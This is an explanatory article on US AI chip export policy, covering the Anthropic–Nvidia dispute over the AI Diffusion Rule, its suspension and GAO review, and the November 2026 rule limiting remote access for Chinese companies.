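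Anthropic also argued that the existing controls on China were working. It cited figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that American developers had increased the computing power used for training about fivefold a year since late 2021, compared with threefold for Chinese developers. But the first chip controls came in October 2022, so they cannot have caused the start of the slowdown. The figures also provide little evidence on whether capping sales to Brazil or Poland would have slowed China further.

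Anthropic had its own commercial interests. It competed with Chinese AI developers and needed enormous numbers of chips when, by its own account, supply was short. Chips that Nvidia could not sell to capped countries would have been available to American buyers, including the cloud companies that supply Anthropic. But Anthropic's models ran partly on Nvidia hardware, so the company was publicly criticising an important supplier.

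### Baby bumps and lobsters

In both documents Anthropic wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed graphics chips "alongside live lobsters". Nvidia replied on 1 May. A spokesperson said American firms should innovate "rather than tell tall tales" about people smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" (Fortune). The spokesperson also said that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI" (CNBC, reposted by the Times of Ahmedabad, 2025).

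Both smuggling incidents Anthropic described were real. For the first, it cited a 2022 news report about a woman who faked a pregnancy to carry more than 200 processors into China, but these were ordinary Intel computer processors, not AI chips. For the second, it cited a 2023 PC Magazine report about drivers from Hong Kong who had packed Nvidia graphics chips with lobsters. Anthropic did not say what kind of graphics chips they were. Nvidia was right that nobody had shown a two-ton AI system being smuggled this way.

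The more serious evidence was also uneven. Anthropic cited a South Korean company that had sent 53,000 banned chips, worth $12 million, to China. That is about $226 per chip, while an H100 cost roughly $23,500 by Anthropic's own figures, so these were almost certainly not leading AI chips.

Anthropic had a much more relevant example in a $390 million case in Singapore. It wrote that prosecutors there had accused firms of sending servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI developer. The charges were for deceiving the server suppliers, and Singapore's government said it did not know for certain where the servers had ended up. Anthropic also cited a report in The Information, a technology news site, that several smuggling networks had handled deals worth more than $100 million. Nvidia responded to the baby bump and lobster examples but not to the Singapore case or the report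 on smuggling networks.

### Nvidia's lobbying and the H20

Nvidia lobbied against the rule before BIS issued it, but its federal disclosures are a poor measure of the effort. Companies have to report their total lobbying spending each quarter and the issues they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each issue. The disclosures also leave out much of the influence of a chief executive who can talk to the president directly.

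Huang met Trump at the White House on 31 January 2025, eleven days after the inauguration. In early April, according to NPR, Huang attended a $1 million-a-head dinner at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. NPR reported on 9 April that after the dinner the administration had dropped a plan to restrict the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China.

The reprieve did not last. Nvidia told investors that the government informed it the same day, 9 April, that it would need a licence to export H20 chips to China. On 14 April, the day Nvidia announced plans for up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States, officials told the company that the requirement would last indefinitely. Nvidia at first expected charges of up to $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, and later recorded $4.5 billion.

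The H20 requirement was separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, so repealing the rule would not have restored H20 sales. Nvidia was fighting both restrictions at once, and it lost on the H20 despite Huang's access to Trump. Anthropic praised the H20 restriction and also supported the rule.

Huang travelled to China in mid-April and met trade officials there. On 30 April, the day Anthropic published its blog post, he was back at the White House, speaking beside Trump at an "Investing in America" event (CNBC's *Nvidia says Anthropic is telling 'tall tales'* (2025)). The rule's compliance deadline was then 15 days away.

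## How the rule was dropped in 2025 and replaced in 2026

On 7 May 2025, eight days before companies had to comply, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration planned to drop the AI Diffusion Rule. A Commerce Department spokesperson confirmed this the same day, called the rule "overly complex" and "overly bureaucratic", and promised a much simpler one. Reuters had reported a week earlier that officials were thinking of replacing the rule's three tiers with agreements between governments.

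Nvidia welcomed the news, saying that with the rule "revoked", America would have a "once-in-a-generation opportunity to lead the next industrial revolution". But the administration did not revoke the rule until 18 months later.

The formal announcement came the following week in two slightly different versions. A PDF dated 12 May said the department had "initiated" a rescission of the rule, while the webpage posted on 13 May used the word "announced", according to *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The PDF's file name begins with "05.07", so officials may have had a draft ready on 7 May, the day of the first reports. In both versions, the department told companies that BIS had instructed its enforcement staff not to enforce the rule.

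### The official reasons and Nvidia's

BIS said it was dropping the rule mainly because it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status".

Nvidia had already made the first two arguments in January. Neither Nvidia nor BIS estimated either effect. The third reason, that the rule offended allies, was closer to what Poland, Switzerland and the European Commission had been saying, and Finkle's statement had not mentioned it.

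BIS did not repeat Nvidia's arguments that the rule would have controlled gaming PCs or that Biden's officials had written it in secret. It also did not repeat Finkle's claim that the rule would do nothing for security, and it took chip diversion seriously in the three guidance documents it issued with the announcement.

In one document, BIS warned that Huawei had probably developed or made its Ascend chips in breach of US export controls, so anyone using them risked breaking American law. In its announcement, BIS at first said that using them "anywhere in the world" was a violation, but it softened this within days. BIS evidently shared Huang's worry about Huawei's exports, but it responded by threatening the buyers.

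Another document dealt with AI training for Chinese companies. Chip exporters and cloud providers might need a licence if they knew a model was meant for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Renting computing power to Chinese companies for ordinary commercial use remained legal.

The last one listed warning signs of diversion, such as a data centre that could not show it had enough power and cooling for the chips it had ordered.

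### The Gulf deals

On 13 May, while Trump was visiting Riyadh, Nvidia announced a deal with Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund. Humain would start with 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and buy several hundred thousand chips over five years. Two days later the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced plans for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement to let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with about a fifth going to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies.

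These numbers were far above the old caps. Humain's first 18,000 GB300 chips would have used 82 percent of Saudi Arabia's cap for 2025 to 2027 even if each had only the TPP of the less powerful B200, about 36,000. The reported annual figure for the UAE was more than 20 times a country's three-year cap. Some of the chips could have gone through validated end users, which had separate allocations, but the rule would have allowed far less than the full amount.

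Nvidia still needed licences to ship these chips after the rule was dropped, because older controls had required them for advanced chips going to both countries since 2023. The Commerce Department did not approve the first large shipments until November 2025, when it allowed Humain and G42 up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each. The Blackwell generation includes the B200 and GB300.

So the administration kept its bargaining power over the two Gulf states. It could still refuse a licence or attach conditions, and without a cap it could approve any number of chips. It gave up this power over countries such as Poland and Malaysia, where most buyers had not needed a licence before the AI Diffusion Rule and in practice would not need one now.

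### Eighteen months on the books

The rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US regulations, even though BIS was not enforcing it. An exporter reading the code in early 2026 would have found a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, and would have learned of the non-enforcement policy only from a press release. In principle, a later government could have started enforcing the rule. The law firm Pillsbury said companies had to make "risk-based decisions" about compliance.

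In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the announcement counted as a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect and gives Congress 60 days to reject them by a special procedure. The Commerce Department replied that it had done no more than announce the start of a process and explain how it would use its enforcement discretion.

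On 12 May 2026 the GAO agreed with the department about the planned repeal, because the department had not yet taken any steps to carry it out. But it disagreed about non-enforcement, because that decision applied to every company, was not a draft, and removed the licensing and reporting duties the rule would have imposed. The department had also told the GAO that non-enforcement would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", which made it hard to argue that the policy was an internal matter. The GAO concluded that the department should have submitted the policy to Congress first.

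The GAO had reached the opposite conclusion about a student loan policy in 2024. The Education Department had suspended some penalties for missed payments for a year, but borrowers still owed the money and interest kept building. The Commerce Department, by contrast, had set aside the whole AI Diffusion Rule with no end date.

The decision did not lead BIS to enforce the rule. But it complicates Nvidia's complaint about legislative review, because the Trump administration suspended the rule without the review that the GAO thought the law required.

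### Whether Chinese companies could buy chips without a licence

The suspension also caused doubt about whether the 2023 licence requirement for buyers abroad with Chinese parent companies still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance confirming that it did.

In June, Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reported that Chinese companies might have bought Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences while the rules were in doubt. Citing Bloomberg, it also reported that Trump officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap. The article put the gap at 18 months, but only about twelve and a half months passed between the May 2025 announcement and the guidance.

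The doubt came from the way BIS had drafted the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule moved the 2023 requirement from § 744.23 of the export regulations to § 742.6, which also contained the new worldwide requirement (Holland & Knight, 2026). When BIS stopped enforcing the rule, the old text was no longer in § 744.23 and the new text was part of a rule that BIS had told its staff to ignore, so companies asked whether the 2023 requirement still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) also attributes the ambiguity to the "AI Diffusion Rule rollback".

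The AI Diffusion Rule was therefore part of the cause, but if BIS had enforced it, a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia would still have needed a licence and there would have been no gap. BIS could also have avoided the gap by formally repealing the rule and restoring the old text, or by mentioning the 2023 requirement in its May 2025 announcement.

The reports show that Chinese companies may have had an opportunity to buy chips, but not how many they bought or whether Nvidia knowingly sold any to them. If BIS is right that the requirement never lapsed, any such sales were illegal, and the gap was in how the requirement was understood and enforced.

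### The November 2026 rule

Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November 2026 amid national-security concerns involving the data-centre company Megaspeed. BIS released the replacement rule four days later. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) presented it as the first policy response to the controversy.

But officials had been working on the rule for some time. Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* had already described a "cut-down AI diffusion rule" that officials might share with industry as soon as September. The law firm Wiley called the rule "long-awaited" in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Huang's resignation may have affected the rule's timing but does not explain why the administration wanted one.

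The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, rather than BIS, with writing the rule. "Super intelligence" here means AI, because Trump had ordered the government to change its terminology.

The rule took effect on 19 November, when it appeared in the Federal Register as 91 FR 74970. Like the AI Diffusion Rule, it was an interim final rule. It formally repealed the worldwide licence requirement and the country caps. It also removed the control on closed model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

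BIS kept two parts of the old rule. One was the licence exception for chips that companies need for development, manufacturing or storage. The other extended the authority that the United States claims over many chips made abroad with American technology, so that it covered advanced chips going to any country. The second part matters for Nvidia because factories in Taiwan make most of its chips.

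### The limit on remote access

The largest new control applies to data centres that serve Chinese companies. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will decide applications case by case.

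Using the same TPP figures as before, the threshold comes to:

- H100: 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 chips
- B200: 12,000,000 ÷ 36,000 ≈ 330 chips

This is a low limit for AI training. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800 chips to train its V3 model in 2024, and the H800 has the same TPP as the H100. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the level at which the AI Diffusion Rule began to control closed models.

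The new rule also covers running a finished model, which the AI Diffusion Rule did not. BIS made an exception for "commercial recommender systems", such as the software that chooses which products to show in an online shop or which posts to show in a social media feed.

Morrison Foerster note that BIS counts linked data centres together, so a data-centre company can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several connected sites. The control also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after receiving its chips. Data centres already over the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that carry on without one may "face future export restrictions".

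This was a large change in policy. According to Wiley, BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, and had confirmed this in 2014. Data-centre companies had built businesses on that advice. Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's claims about the legality of some earlier arrangements with Chinese customers "contestable".

### Five countries under new licences

The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cites an "unacceptable risk of diversion" as the reason in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The commerce secretary can add countries, and BIS threatened import restrictions and other penalties against governments that tolerate evasion.

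Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the shipments. Oracle could therefore send chips to its planned data centre in Malaysia without a licence, unless it expected to rent more than 12 million TPP there to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company building a data centre in the same place would need a licence. The chip industry had complained that the AI Diffusion Rule favoured a few giant cloud providers, and the exemption gives the American providers a similar advantage.

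The Brazilian company that wanted 20,000 H100s would need a licence again, but Brazil's cap would no longer apply. A similar company in Poland or Switzerland could buy the chips without one, as long as it had no Chinese parent and did not plan to rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers.

| | AI Diffusion Rule, January 2025 | Replacement rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Countries covered | Licences worldwide, with exceptions for 18 allies and small orders | Licences for countries under the pre-2025 controls, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
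| Caps | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, outside the allied and arms-embargoed groups | None |
| Model weights | Licences for the most powerful closed models | No control |
| Remote access | Limits on renting chips to train frontier models, through conditions on chip buyers | Licences for data centres giving Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million TPP, for training or running models |

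Biden's officials wanted the AI Diffusion Rule to influence where the world's largest AI clusters were built, whoever owned them, while the new rule is mostly meant to keep computing power from Chinese companies. An Indian company can now buy as many chips as it can afford and train a frontier model in India, which the AI Diffusion Rule would have made difficult.

### The reaction

Nvidia responded by halting chip deliveries to South-East Asia by 26 November, according to The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026). TechSpot's *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia* (2026) cited sources who had told the Financial Times that Nvidia and its partners were still working out how to comply. The halt may be short, but the AI Diffusion Rule had never forced Nvidia to stop deliveries to these countries.

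An early estimate suggests that cloud companies are also losing business because of the new rule. The research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers had delayed or cancelled since the rule came out, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). The firm also said that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. That would be about 750,000 chips if each needs about two kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The conversion is rough and relies on one firm's figure, but the result is hard to reconcile with Huang's claim in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion.

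John Moolenaar, the Republican who had urged the Biden administration to go ahead with its rule, also welcomed this one. He said in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". On 17 November, China's commerce ministry warned of countermeasures, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026).

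The rule could still change. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster expect the 12 million TPP threshold and the way BIS adds up linked data centres to be important issues for industry. The Washington Sun reported in early December 2026 that lawmakers were also considering stricter chip export controls in the annual defence bill and were seeking Trump's approval.
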